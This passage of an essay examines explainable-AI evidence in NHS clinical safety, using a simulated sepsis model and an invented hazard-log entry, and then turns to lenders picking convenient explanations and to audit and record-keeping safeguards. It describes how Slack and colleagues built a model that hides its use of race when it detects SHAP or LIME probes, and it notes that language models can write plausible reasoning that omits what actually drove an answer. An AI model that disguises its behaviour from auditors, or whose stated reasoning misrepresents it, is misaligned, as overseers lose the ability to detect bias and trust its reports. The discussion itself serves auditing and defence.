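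*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a framework to fill this gap. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is not NHS policy. It adds explanation evidence at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying its release and monitoring it afterwards. It puts that evidence into documents that hospitals and manufacturers already keep.

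Gigiu illustrates it with a simulated model that predicts sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results. It was not a live deployment. The example runs as follows:

1. The team averages SHAP values over many cases. The model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count, and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis.
2. The team concludes that the model may miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual, and enters this in the hazard log.
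3. A failure modes and effects analysis sets out how the model could fail, what would happen to patients and what might prevent it.
4. The developers augment the training data and retrain the model.
5. New SHAP values and plots show a better balance between inputs, and LIME explanations of individual cases fit the expected physiology. These results go into the safety case.
6. Clinicians review contrasting cases on a dashboard to check that the model's reasons make sense.
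7. The monitoring plan schedules regular checks for changes in the explanations.

The early steps use explanations well, to turn an odd pattern into a specific danger that someone can test. The later steps are weaker. Gigiu gives no figures for missed sepsis before or after retraining, so the example doesn't show that patients are safer, only that the explanations look better. Giving lactate more weight could even make the warnings less useful, because doctors often order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. Epic's first sepsis model had the same problem with antibiotic orders.

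A hazard log entry should therefore include results for patients as well as attributions. An invented entry for this model might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model misses sepsis in patients with a normal white cell count |
| Explanation evidence | White cell count has the largest average SHAP value (version 2.1, compared with all admissions in 2025) |
| Outcome evidence | Missed 40 of 100 such patients, against 20 of 100 others |
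| Control | Retrain the model, and use NEWS for these patients until then |
| Close the entry when | A new version misses at most 25 of 100 on fresh data, without more false alerts |
| Responsible | Clinical safety officer, review on 1 March |

The monitoring plan also needs to track outcomes. Gigiu writes that shifts in explanations can indicate emerging bias or falling performance. This is true of some faults, but not of concept drift when the inputs stay the same. For language models, Gigiu suggests recording summaries of the model's written reasoning. These summaries are also weak evidence on their own, because a model can write plausible reasoning that leaves out what influenced its answer.

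Gigiu recognises that explanations may be incomplete or unfaithful to the model, and rightly treats them as corroborating evidence alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. This approach would also suit the monitoring that Article 72 requires, which Gigiu cites under the number it had in an earlier draft of the Act.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Critics object that an organisation can make its decision first and then pick an explanation that justifies it. The lender in the earlier example could calculate the 23-year-old's reasons with both baselines and send whichever sounded better. With several methods, baselines and ways of grouping inputs, it could choose from dozens of explanations, many of which could be technically correct.

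Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Slack and colleagues, cited by Günther and colleagues, showed in 2020 how to fool SHAP and LIME. A dishonest lender could build a model that uses race to decide on real applicants but switches to a harmless rule when it detects the unrealistic records that both methods generate. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless rule.

One option is for the lender to write down its baseline, fill-in rule and groups of inputs before it sees any applications, and use them for everyone. It could then no longer tailor the explanation method to a single refusal. But it could still choose the method that makes its model look best overall, so it should also record which alternatives it tried and how their results differed.

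The lender should also store what it needs to reproduce each explanation: the model version, the applicant's record, the baseline data, the software settings and the notice it sent. If the software samples at random, the lender should keep the random seed, a number that lets it repeat the same sample. Without the seed, nobody could tell whether a mismatch between the original explanation and the reproduced one came from sampling noise or from tampering. The lender may need to keep these files longer than the law requires, because a loan can run for many years. Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for a deployer's logs, and Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months.

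Stored files are of little use unless someone independent checks them. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of refusals and recalculate the reasons. If 5% of the notices were false, a sample of 20 would include at least one false notice 64% of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so more than 99% of the time. In the deception that Slack and colleagues described, recalculating the SHAP values would only repeat the false explanation, so to catch it the auditor would also need to compare the model's decisions on real applicants who were alike except for race. A lender may choose a lenient auditor, so the regulator should appoint the auditor or at least pick the cases.
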